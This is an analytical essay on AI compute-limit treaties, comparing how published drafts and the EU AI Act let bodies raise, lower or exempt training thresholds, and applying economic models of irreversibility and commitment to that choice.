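# Should a treaty body be able to raise AI compute limits, or only lower them?

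## What would a treaty body be allowed to change?

A compute limit is a legal cap on the amount of computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Several groups have drafted treaties around such a cap to prevent, or at least postpone, superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No such treaty is in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out one full-length draft, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above a fixed amount of computation, track the specialised chips that do the computing, and restrict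 research that could undermine the ban.

In a post explaining its choice of compute limits, MIRI says that it is not tied to the numbers and that regulators could update them once the agreement exists. A treaty can give that job to an international organ, called a treaty body, which can revise the limit without a new treaty. It is much less clear whether the body should be able to raise the limit as well as lower it. If the limit is too high, someone may lawfully train a catastrophic system, and if it is too low, the world loses medical, scientific and commercial uses that would have been safe. A body that can only lower the limit can correct the first mistake but not the second.

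### What the limit measures

A modern AI system is a network of numerical settings called weights, and the largest systems have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training finds useful values for the weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Each repetition consists of additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. The total number of FLOP in a training run is the standard measure of its size.

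A training run's total compute depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they work and for how long. MIRI calculates that sixteen H100s (an Nvidia chip made for AI work) would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations (FLOP), which implies roughly 10^15 operations per chip per second. At the same speed, a thousand chips would finish in about twelve days. A run of that size would cost around a million dollars, which is small by industry standards.

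The two most important figures in the draft by Scher and colleagues are the training limit, 10^24 FLOP, and the monitoring threshold, 10^22 FLOP. The draft would ban any training run above the limit. For runs between the two figures, developers would need approval and would have to accept monitoring. Below the threshold, they could train without telling anyone. The draft would also ban post-training, which is further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

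These limits would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. By 2025 developers had trained some thirty models with more than 10^25 FLOP. A commenter on MIRI's post pointed out that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 also use compute thresholds, set at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively. Those laws give extra duties to developers of models above the thresholds, while the treaty would ban training above a limit ten to a hundred times lower.

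The drafters use computation as a stand-in for capabilities. MIRI says that a treaty would ideally place its thresholds directly on capabilities, but developers learn what a system can do only after they have trained it, when it may be too late to contain it. They can estimate the FLOP before the run begins, so a treaty can forbid the run in advance. Inspectors can also look for the chips, because frontier training (training of the most capable systems) takes thousands of expensive ones that come from a handful of factories.

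Because compute is only a stand-in for danger, nobody can say which compute limit corresponds to which danger. Scaling laws relate training compute to a model's error when it predicts text it has not seen. But a given reduction in that error does not translate neatly into an ability such as automating AI research, and the laws hold only while algorithms and data quality stay fixed, which at present they do not. MIRI accordingly describes its own limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, is too little to produce superintelligence. It set the limit below today's frontier out of caution, since no evidence shows that danger starts at 10^24. The first limit in such a treaty could easily be too high or too low.

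### Why an unchanged limit loosens

Even a well-chosen limit would go out of date, because better algorithms and data let developers get the same capability from less computation. This improvement is usually called algorithmic efficiency. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given capability level falls about threefold each year.

Suppose a limit of 10^24 FLOP takes effect and that rate continues. One year later, about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP is enough to achieve what took 10^24 at the start, so a treaty body that wants to hold permitted capability constant must cut the limit to that figure. If it leaves the limit alone, permitted capability rises without a vote. After one year, developers may lawfully build systems that would have needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the limit took effect, and after two years, systems that would have needed 9 × 10^24.

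If the requirement falls by a factor of *k* every year, the limit that keeps capability constant after *t* years is 10^24 divided by *k* to the power *t*. The table gives this limit for threefold and sixfold annual falls.

| Years since the limit took effect | Limit needed if the requirement falls threefold a year | Limit needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
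| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^20 |

The limit starts at a hundred times the monitoring threshold. It falls to the threshold when *k* to the power *t* equals 100, which takes log 100 / log *k* years, or about 4.2 years at threefold and about 2.6 years at sixfold. The true rate is uncertain. Threefold is a single estimate from 2024, and MIRI wrote that more recent data appeared to show a much faster trend. The sixfold column only illustrates how much the timetable depends on the rate.

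All of this assumes that algorithmic research continues. The draft would restrict it, including research into methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" for general-purpose systems, as MIRI quotes the text. Inspectors of monitored runs would probably also check that developers used only algorithms from before the agreement. If those rules worked perfectly, the same amount of compute would go as far in the treaty's fourth year as on its first day, and the body would not need to lower the limit to offset better algorithms. The rules would probably work less than perfectly against secret research. They also could not undo progress made between the drafting of the limit and the treaty taking effect, a period that MIRI puts at roughly one to two years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, 10^24 FLOP would go three to nine times as far on the treaty's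 first day as when the drafters picked the number.

The body also could not keep lowering the limit indefinitely. Once the limit reached 10^22 FLOP, which is also the monitoring threshold, no training would be both legal and monitored. A developer could train just below that figure without telling anyone and match the capability that the treaty originally banned. The body would then have to lower the monitoring threshold too, which would subject ordinary computing to monitoring. MIRI chose 10^22 partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident. It also doubts that inspectors could reliably monitor clusters as small as sixteen H100s, which at the speed given above would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Another commenter on the post argued that if 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, a single H100 could do the training in about 27 hours, and no government could realistically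 police that.

### Four ways to write the power

Suppose the treaty starts with a limit of 10^24 FLOP and the body cuts it to 10^23 after two years, close to the figure in the threefold column. Some years later, the body concludes that it cut too far, or that safety research has made larger systems acceptable. Its options then depend on the wording of its mandate.

Under one-way authority, the body may lower the limit but never raise it. The limit therefore stays at 10^23 or falls, and each cut is permanent unless the parties amend the treaty.

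A treaty ceiling is an intermediate rule. The body may reverse all or part of its own cuts, but it may not raise the limit above 10^24, the figure the negotiators originally set in the treaty.

If the treaty body can raise the compute limit as well as lower it, then good enough evidence, or enough pressure, could lead it to set the limit at 10^25 FLOP, a level that no party accepted when joining.

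The remaining option is to keep the limit and let the body exempt named activities from it. A group of hospitals, for instance, might be allowed to train a diagnostic model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP while the limit for everyone else stayed at 10^23. According to MIRI, the draft lets the body exempt specialised runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes. Exemptions could accompany any of the other three rules, but they matter most where the body cannot raise the limit, because they are then the only way to exceed it.

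These labels describe changes to the compute limit, but the capability it permits can change quite differently because algorithms become more efficient. A body that can only lower the limit can still let more capable systems through by leaving it unchanged. If efficiency triples each year, two years without a cut permit as much extra capability as a ninefold increase in the limit would if algorithms stood still. So a rule that the FLOP limit can only go down does not keep danger from rising unless the body also has a duty to keep cutting.

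Technical progress alone never justifies raising the limit, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. A body that raises the limit must therefore believe either that an earlier cut was a mistake or that the world can now safely live with more capable systems than before. The power to raise it matters most if the research restrictions succeed. If algorithms stopped improving, leaving the limit unchanged would no longer allow more capable systems over time, and the only lawful way to build one would be under a higher limit or an exemption.

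### Delegated revision and amendment

Under all four rules, the states that wrote the treaty can still amend it, whatever powers they give the treaty body. If the body can only lower the limit, the states can raise it by amending the treaty.

The two procedures differ in who must act. In delegated revision, the body uses a power that the parties granted when they joined, and its decision binds all of them without new ratification. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer, has a procedure with this effect, called adjustment, for some of its controls. An amendment changes the text of the treaty and normally binds only the states that ratify it. Ratification can take years, and in the meantime some parties may be under the new limit and others under the old one. Having two limits in force at once would be a serious defect in a rule meant to stop states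 from racing each other.

The contrast is subtler when very few states are in charge. In MIRI's draft, a technical body updates the thresholds under an Executive Council that at first consists of just the United States and China. As MIRI describes the arrangement, either government can veto an update, and an amendment needs consensus on the Council, so each government can block a higher limit by either route. The routes differ when a government does nothing. An update from the technical body stands unless a member objects, whereas an amendment fails unless every member agrees. A government that is distracted, divided or unsure would therefore let the technical body raise a limit but would hold up an increase made by amendment.

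### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty limits training computation, and the current talks between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have much more modest aims. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for communication about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding,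 and quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site UDN, but it is unclear whether it took place. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

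## What powers of revision do the published drafts give?

At least three published drafts set out a compute treaty article by article, and all of them would let an international body raise the limit as well as lower it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP two years before MIRI's team chose the same figure. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The agreement by Scher and colleagues shares much of its wording with the book's draft but puts different governments in charge.

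David A. Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, has proposed a set of rules instead of a treaty. According to the proposal's title in the AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* index, the rules are meant to reduce the risk of a "lab leak" during training, in which a dangerous system escapes before it is finished.

Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that ways to weaken or end such agreements have received little attention because early work concentrated on the restrictions. The revision clauses in the published drafts are correspondingly short, and some have effects that may be unintended.

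The table compares the four proposals with the European Union's AI Act, which is already in force and allows the European Commission to change a compute threshold. Exceeding that threshold triggers duties but not a ban.

| Text | Who may lower the figure | Who may raise it | Who may grant exemptions | If nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | A yearly conference of the parties, with no stated voting rule; later an agency | The same bodies; the agency may also "lift" the limit on compelling evidence | Nobody | The figure stays |
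| Dalrymple | A neutral board of experts, by vote | Nobody has to act: the figure rises every day on a schedule | A supermajority of the board, plus every party | The figure keeps rising |
| If Anyone Builds It | The technical staff, with a majority of the Executive Council members voting; the Director-General alone for thirty days | The same | Two thirds of the Council, for activities that the Director-General considers safe | The old figure stays or returns |
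| Scher and colleagues | The technical body, unless the US or China vetoes; the Director-General alone for thirty days | The same | The technical body, subject to the same vetoes | The old figure stays or returns |
| EU AI Act (duties only) | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council of the EU objects | The same | The Commission, if a developer shows that its model poses no systemic risk | The figure stays |

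Only Dalrymple's board can lower the figure but not raise it, and under his rules the schedule raises it anyway. None of the texts has a treaty ceiling. All three treaties create two-way authority, but they differ greatly in how hard it is to use.

### The agency in Miotti's treaty

The articles of Miotti's draft treaty give wider powers of revision than its summary describes. The summary says that the thresholds "will need to be lowered over time" because algorithms improve, and it does not mention raising them.

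Article III has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, but it does not specify how many of them must agree to change it. The treaty would take effect sixty days after the second ratification, so the first conference might consist of two states, which could settle the matter between themselves. With a hundred parties, the missing rule would become a serious problem because it would be unclear whether a single objector could block a cut.

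Under Article VI, the parties must negotiate to create an international agency, which would be responsible for "adjusting" the limit. The agency would also adjust a lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, above which governments must regulate developers. Under the same article, the limit "may be lifted" if there is compelling evidence that human-level AI and superintelligence can be built and deployed safely.

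It matters whether "lifted" means abolished or merely raised. If it means abolished, which seems the more natural reading, the evidence requirement applies only to ending the limit altogether. An increase from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would be an ordinary adjustment, and the agency could make it without meeting any stated standard of proof. If "lifted" means raised, even a small increase would have to wait for compelling evidence that superintelligence is safe. That would be close to a one-way rule in practice. (What the evidence should be is a separate problem, taken up under "What evidence should be enough to raise the limit?")

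The wording also seems to let the agency, which hopes to build superintelligence, judge for itself whether it can do so safely. Article VI gives it the job of researching highly powerful AI systems to learn how to control them. The evidence it needs is that "they are able to safely build and deploy" such systems, and "they" most plausibly refers to the agency.

Superintelligence would remain illegal even if the agency lifted the compute limit. Article II separately bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they use, and Article VI does not let the agency suspend that ban. To remove it, the parties would have to change the treaty itself. The treaty has no amendment procedure, but they could still change it by general consent.

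Miotti's treaty has no exemption clause, so a medical model that needed 2 × 10^24 FLOP could not be trained until the limit rose for everyone.

### A limit that rises every day

Dalrymple's rules reverse the usual default by raising their two compute thresholds slightly every calendar day, on a schedule fixed in advance. Inspectors must oversee any training run above the lower threshold, and runs above the higher one are forbidden without special permission. The gradual rise is meant to avoid the sudden jump in capability that might follow the end of a pause, when developers who had been waiting all start large runs at once.

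The thresholds come down only when someone discovers a way to train with less computation. A neutral international board of experts then votes on a cut, through a formal process meant to be very fast. Loosening the limits, by contrast, requires no decision.

Suppose the daily rise is 0.1 per cent, so that the limit grows by about 44 per cent a year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, permitted capability grows as much as it would if the limit rose 4.3-fold and algorithms stayed the same. To hold capability constant, the board would have to cut the limit by a factor of 4.3 every year, compared with a factor of three if there were no daily rise. If the board deadlocked, the limit and algorithmic efficiency would both keep rising.

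The grounds for lowering the limit are also narrow. The board can lower it in response to discoveries about efficiency, but evidence that existing systems are more dangerous than expected would not clearly qualify. Inspectors could still pause an individual run if they saw signs of danger.

Permission to exceed the higher threshold is much harder to get than a general increase. A developer would have to convince a supermajority of the board that its safety mechanisms are adequate, and every party's representatives would have to agree. A developer refused an exemption could wait until the scheduled threshold reaches the size of its run.

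A schedule for raising the limit is predictable, so developers have less reason to lobby and states know when the restrictions will ease. But it relies on a guess, made at the start, about how quickly the world will learn to handle more capable systems, and the limit rises even if safety research stalls.

### Majority and two-thirds votes in the book's treaty

The If Anyone Builds It draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with an Executive Council of fifteen members. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other parties fill ten by election. Each member has one vote, and nobody has a veto. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General does the expert work.

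Article IV says that the Secretariat "may modify" the limit through the process in Article III. The Director-General proposes a change and seeks consensus in the Council. If there is none after 24 hours, the Council decides by a majority of members present and voting. Article XIV confirms that a majority vote can change definitions and implementation methods.

The Council can grant an exemption, which the draft calls a carve-out, by a two-thirds majority if the Director-General also considers the activity safe. Runs above 10^24 FLOP remain under the agency's oversight.

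With all fifteen members voting, raising the limit for the whole world appears to need eight votes, while exempting one named activity needs ten. Suppose some hospitals want to train a diagnostic model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Council votes nine to six in their favour. The exemption would fail, but the same nine members could raise the general limit to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The hospitals could then train their model, and everyone else could train general-purpose systems with that much compute.

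The Council can act with only ten of its fifteen members present. If all ten vote, six governments can raise the limit, and fewer can if some abstain. Those six need not include the United States or China.

The rule on exemptions may be stricter because an exemption benefits particular companies or countries, so others may suspect favouritism, whereas a general limit treats everyone alike. The drafters may also have had cuts in mind when they chose a simple majority for changing the limits, since delaying a cut may be dangerous. But the text applies the simple majority to any modification, including increases.

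One partial protection in the draft is that the Director-General has to propose the change. The nine members in the example could not replace a Director-General who refused, because appointing or recalling one takes two thirds of the vote. This protection depends heavily on a single official.

The other protection is Article XIV's distinction between a technical change and a fundamental revision of an article's purpose. A fundamental revision needs an amendment, which any one party can block by voting against it. States opposed to a large increase would argue that it defeats the purpose of Article IV, which is to keep training well short of superintelligence. If they were right, the increase would need the acceptance of every party instead of eight votes. The draft does not specify how large a change must be to count as fundamental. A party could raise the matter as a dispute, but the Executive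 Council, which helps adjudicate disputes, would then be ruling on its own vote.

The reporting clause also causes a problem. It requires parties to report runs "between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP", so its upper figure is fixed instead of tied to the current limit. If the Council raised the limit to 10^25, a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be legal but would not have to be reported unless the Secretariat also changed that clause. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a report for any run above the monitoring threshold.

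### Thirty days and two vetoes

Both 2025 treaties include an emergency power. Where "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General may change the limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Approval requires a majority in the book's treaty and the consent of every Council member, initially the United States and China, in the agreement by Scher and colleagues.

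Suppose tests show that a model trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP can do much of the work of an AI researcher. The Director-General cuts the limit from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The United States supports the cut, but China suspects it is meant to protect an American lead and refuses to approve it. On the thirty-first day the limit returns to 10^24 FLOP and no longer forbids repeating that training run. Under the book's treaty, eight votes would keep the same cut in place even if the United States and China both opposed it.

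Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus makes their agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. It does, but it also makes the thresholds harder to tighten. Blocking a cut can be as dangerous as approving an increase, particularly if algorithms are still improving.

An emergency cut is also less durable than an ordinary one. An ordinary cut stands unless a government vetoes it, but an emergency cut lapses after thirty days if either government fails to respond. A careful Director-General would presumably issue the emergency cut and start the ordinary procedure on the same day, which would guard against a government's failure to respond but not against a veto.

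The article leaves open whether the Director-General could renew an expired cut for another thirty days. Repeated renewals might keep a disputed cut in force indefinitely. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and a government that had just refused to approve the cut would probably veto its renewal. It might also claim the right to veto the original cut before the thirty days were over, since the general veto clause makes no exception for emergencies.

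The deadlock matters less because Article IV of the agreement by Scher and colleagues requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site for every run above the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and either side may refuse. After the cut in the example lapsed, American inspectors could therefore still withhold approval from every run above 2 × 10^23 FLOP, in China or anywhere else covered by the agreement. Either government can in effect hold monitored training below the official limit on its own, but it needs the other's approval to permit any monitored run.

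This also reduces the danger that an increase passes while a government is distracted. Even if the technical body's new limit stood because nobody vetoed it, no developer could use it until both sets of inspectors had signed. By contrast, the book's treaty treats a reported run as approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days, although the agency can extend the period.

Having inspectors refuse runs is still an awkward substitute for lowering the limit. The agreement gives no criteria for refusal, and a government whose developers were repeatedly refused could retaliate by blocking the other side's runs. Refusals also have no effect below 10^22 FLOP, so if the danger came from smaller runs, only revising the thresholds would address it.

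Scher and colleagues expect that the Council might grow. They argue for keeping the number of decision-makers small so that the agreement can adapt quickly, and under their voting rule each new member would add another veto over cuts, increases and exemptions. Parties outside the Council may recommend amendments to it but have no vote on the limit.

### Emergency increases

The emergency clause refers to "changes" to the thresholds and does not restrict them to cuts. A Director-General might argue, for example, that a country outside the treaty is close to building a dangerous system, that the parties urgently need a more capable model for their defence, and that failing to raise the limit is therefore the inaction that poses the security risk.

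At the speed used earlier, ten thousand H100s would complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days, so a developer could train a model on that scale during a thirty-day increase. The model would still exist after the increase lapsed and the old limit returned. A temporary cut is easier to reverse, because developers can do what they could do before once it lapses.

The double inspection in the agreement by Scher and colleagues would prevent a Director-General from doing this alone. The book's treaty has no check beyond the agency's own review of the run. Replacing "changes" with "reductions" in the emergency clause would fix the problem in either text without affecting the ordinary power to raise the limit.

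### Loosening the rules without raising the limit

The technical bodies in both 2025 treaties can change more than the FLOP limit. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body also maintains a whitelist of permitted AI techniques, which it can revise through the same procedure it uses to change the limit. Runs above the monitoring threshold may use only techniques on the list.

Adding an efficient technique to the list could permit as much new capability as raising the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. If the technical body approved a future technique with the same effect, a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what had previously taken 7.2 × 10^24, with no change to the official limit.

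The technical body can also adjust the size above which clusters must be monitored. The drafts set this threshold at the computing power of sixteen H100s, which would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the body raised it to 160, an unmonitored cluster could get there in about 73 days, which would make the ban much easier to evade without changing its wording.

The way computation is counted also matters, because a less inclusive count would let a developer train a larger model under the same limit. Dalrymple would count all the computation in a model's history, including that of any earlier model used to generate its training data. He would also weight operations by numerical precision, so that a 32-bit multiplication counts for 1.3 units and an 8-bit one for 1.0. The 2025 treaties use a different method, and both let the technical staff propose changes to technical definitions.

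A treaty that allowed the body only to lower the limit would therefore have to restrict these other powers too. Otherwise the body could loosen the treaty by changing the whitelist, the cluster size or the method of counting, without raising the 10^24 limit.

### When the parties cannot agree

Both 2025 treaties have unlimited duration, so the restrictions stay in place if the parties deadlock over easing them. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement with a compute limit like the one proposed by Scher and colleagues, and recommends that this agreement end after five years instead of running indefinitely. During that time, a new organisation would work out conditions for raising the limit in gradual steps. The parties would then need to agree to those conditions. If they could not, the agreement would end unless they agreed to extend it by two years.

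Refusing to agree has opposite effects under the two approaches. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, a Council member that wants to keep the present limit can veto an increase. Under Finke's plan, a party that wants no limit can refuse both the proposed conditions and the extension, then wait for the agreement to expire. Finke recognises part of this problem, noting that developers who expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse could spend its final years preparing for a burst of training. A longer term would only postpone the problem. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models.

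Finke still gives the final decision to the parties because some governments will worry about AI more than others, and an organisation acting alone might choose conditions that many of them found too lax or too strict. Alternatively, the agreement could name a smaller group of parties whose consent is enough. That would make deadlock less likely, but the remaining parties would have to accept a level of risk they had not approved.

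A party that loses the argument can also leave. Here the drafts differ sharply:

| Text | Notice required | What the departing state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Finke | 4 months | Point to extraordinary events |
| Miotti | 6 months | State the extraordinary events that endanger its supreme interests |
| If Anyone Builds It | 12 months | Also give up or disable its large chip clusters under supervision |
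| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | The same |

Finke bases the four months on the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. Finke wants the parties to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of an outside country that has just obtained enough chips to train at the limit, and would drop the withdrawal clause if no such country existed.

The 2025 treaties make leaving much harder than Miotti's treaty does. A state that withdraws from them remains subject to "protective actions", which range from sanctions to military strikes on its AI hardware if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Under Miotti's treaty, a government denied a higher limit could leave in six months and train what it liked, whereas under the 2025 treaties it would have to surrender the chips it wanted to use. The voting rules therefore matter more in the 2025 treaties,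 because whoever controls the revision clause has much firmer control over the limit.

### The European threshold

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that could create systemic risk. The developer may still train and sell the model, but must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

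Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold by a delegated act, a measure that has legal force without going through the full legislative process. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by three more. If neither objects, the change takes effect throughout the EU. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold this way, so the power is an existing example of the two-way authority that the treaty drafts propose.

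The reason for using the power is quite different, however. The Commission is to amend the threshold when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. But if hardware improves and runs of 10^25 FLOP become routine, the same clause could justify raising it, so that the extra duties still apply only to the leading models. A treaty that copied this wording would let the limit rise as the industry used more compute, whether or not larger systems had become safer.

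The EU can use such a standard because its threshold only selects models for closer attention. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds this way, to identify potentially risky models. Developers would then notify regulators and have those models evaluated, and the results would help determine what precautions are appropriate. The paper also recommends that regulators update the thresholds as the technology changes and combine them with other measures. A threshold that is too low subjects some harmless models to unnecessary scrutiny, while one that is too high may miss a risky model, though regulators can still examine that model after training.

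Keep the Future Human, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, proposes both hard caps on computation and stricter legal liability for developers. One way to avoid the stricter liability is to stay below a separate compute threshold, at least ten times lower than the caps. A body that cut the caps tenfold would have to lower this threshold too, or a developer could train right up to the new caps under ordinary liability.

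## Is it better to let the body only lower the limit?

All three published treaties would let the body raise the limit, but there is a serious case against giving it that power. A limit that is too high may do irreversible harm, whereas the parties can correct one that is too low by amending the treaty. A body that can raise the limit later may also be unable to convince anyone that it will stay strict. Economists have studied both problems for decades, mostly in work on wilderness, pollution, floods and tariffs. Their models help separate the reasons for setting a low limit from the reasons for never letting the body raise it.

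### Irreversible harm

Once a developer has trained a system that nobody can control, no later vote will undo it. Only a limit that is too high can lead to a permanent mistake of this kind, so it seems sensible to let the body lower the limit but not raise it.

This argument supports setting a low limit and demanding good evidence before raising it, but a body with two-way authority can do both. To justify permanent cuts, one must also believe that the body would misjudge such evidence so badly that it should never be allowed to act on it. A low limit also causes irreversible harm, because an amendment could permit a medical model in ten years but wouldn't help the patients who needed it sooner.

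A small example shows how much it matters whether a limit can be relaxed later. Suppose there are two periods of a few years each. Systems above a certain size bring a benefit of 10 in each period if they are safe. There is a 10 per cent chance that they are dangerous, in which case allowing them brings no benefit and causes a single loss of 100. Research during the first period will reveal whether they are safe, but if they are dangerous and already exist, it will be too late to prevent the loss.

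| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Allow the systems from the start | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 |
| Ban them in both periods | 0 |
| Ban them at first, then allow them if research finds them safe | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

The best policy is to start strict and relax later. It is better only because the body can act on what the research finds, an advantage economists call option value. A body that can only lower the limit can't follow this policy, because a ban in the first period also applies in the second. It must choose between allowing the systems, which is worth 8, and banning them in both periods, which is worth 0, so it allows them and accepts a 10 per cent chance of disaster.

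A body that cannot undo a cut may therefore hesitate to make one. In the example, a body that can reverse its cuts will impose the ban if the possible loss is above 90, but one whose cuts are permanent will wait until it is above 180. If the possible loss is between those figures, the rule meant to prevent a catastrophe makes one more likely, because the body does not impose the ban. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that firms have a reason to wait for better information before making an investment if they can postpone it but cannot recover its cost. Uncertainty about the future affects such investments especially strongly. The same reasoning applies to a permanent cut in the limit, which can also be postponed but not undone.

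The possibility of amending the treaty justifies a permanent cut only if an amendment is very likely to pass. Let *q* be the probability that the parties would pass an amendment after research found the systems safe. A permanent cut is then worth 9*q*, so the body prefers it to allowing the systems only if *q* is above 8/9, or about 89 per cent. An amendment that needs every party's consent is rarely that likely to pass.

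Someone who expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone will put the loss far above 180, and on that view the body should cut under either rule. The only drawback of one-way authority is then the missed later benefits, which are tiny compared with the loss. This reply works only if the people voting on the cut share that view. Governments that consider the danger real but moderate are likely to hesitate, and the treaty will probably need some of their votes.

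### When learning favours a strict start

The idea of option value comes from the problem of whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that, because preserved land can be developed later but developed land cannot become wilderness again, the prospect of learning more gives preservation an extra value, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. Henry reached a similar result the same year. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains that these proofs apply when benefits are proportional to the amount developed or when the choice is all or nothing.

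The result becomes less certain when people can choose how much risk to take. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a substance that may be toxic. Society consumes some of it in each of two periods, and the damage is proportional to the accumulated total. Between the periods, scientists report on how toxic it is. The paper asks whether society should consume less in the first period if it expects a better report.

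A better report will help society to use the substance efficiently later, which makes society better off on average and gives it less reason to economise now. But society will also react more strongly to a better report, which makes its future consumption more variable and gives it more reason to economise now.

The balance depends on the function *v*, which gives the value society places on different levels of final consumption. Its risk aversion, −*v*″/*v*′, measures society's dislike of risk. Its prudence, −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly a future risk makes society save now. Gollier and colleagues found that better information reduces first-period consumption only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For a common family of functions, risk aversion is γ/*w* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*w*, where γ is relative risk aversion and *w* is consumption. The condition then becomes γ + 1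 > 2γ, so γ must be below 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

In a simulation with γ at 0.5, better information reduced first-period consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when society could not remove the substance once it had accumulated. With γ at 2 and a substance that society could remove, better information increased first-period consumption. So expecting scientific progress is sometimes a reason to be less strict at the start.

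Narain and colleagues think this makes the case for early caution look weaker than it is. They argue that the condition on prudence is sufficient for the result but not necessary, and that the real exceptions are rather special. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the effect holds widely, but that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

AI catastrophe seems closer to the wilderness example than to the toxic substance example. Each extra unit of a pollutant does a little more damage, whereas a single training run might be enough to produce an uncontrollable system. This favours starting with a strict limit that the body can raise later.

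However, all these models assume that the information will become available whatever society does. Some of what people need to know about large AI systems may be impossible to learn without training them. If so, the question could still be open at the end of the first period, and waiting would have gained nothing. Safety research on smaller systems can provide part of the answer, and closely supervised experiments, if exempted from the limit, might provide more.

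A strict limit can also be hard to reverse in practice. Gollier and colleagues discuss work by Kolstad in which society cannot quickly get rid of its pollution-control equipment after learning that the pollution is harmless. That irreversibility favours a more lenient start. A treaty might have the same difficulty if data centres closed and research teams dispersed, since a vote to raise the limit would then take years to have an effect. Waiting would be less valuable, though still more valuable than under a rule that forbade the vote.

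### The commitment problem

The other main argument for one-way authority holds even if the body makes no mistakes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always does what is best in the current situation can end up with a worse outcome than one that follows a fixed rule. This happens even though the government in their model is well informed and wants what society wants, because people base their current decisions on what they expect it to do later.

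Their simplest example is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to live. If people were sure the government would never build dams and levees there, they would build their houses elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, it will be sensible for the government to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the levees. Each decision is reasonable at the time, but together they lead to an expensive result that everybody would have preferred to avoid.

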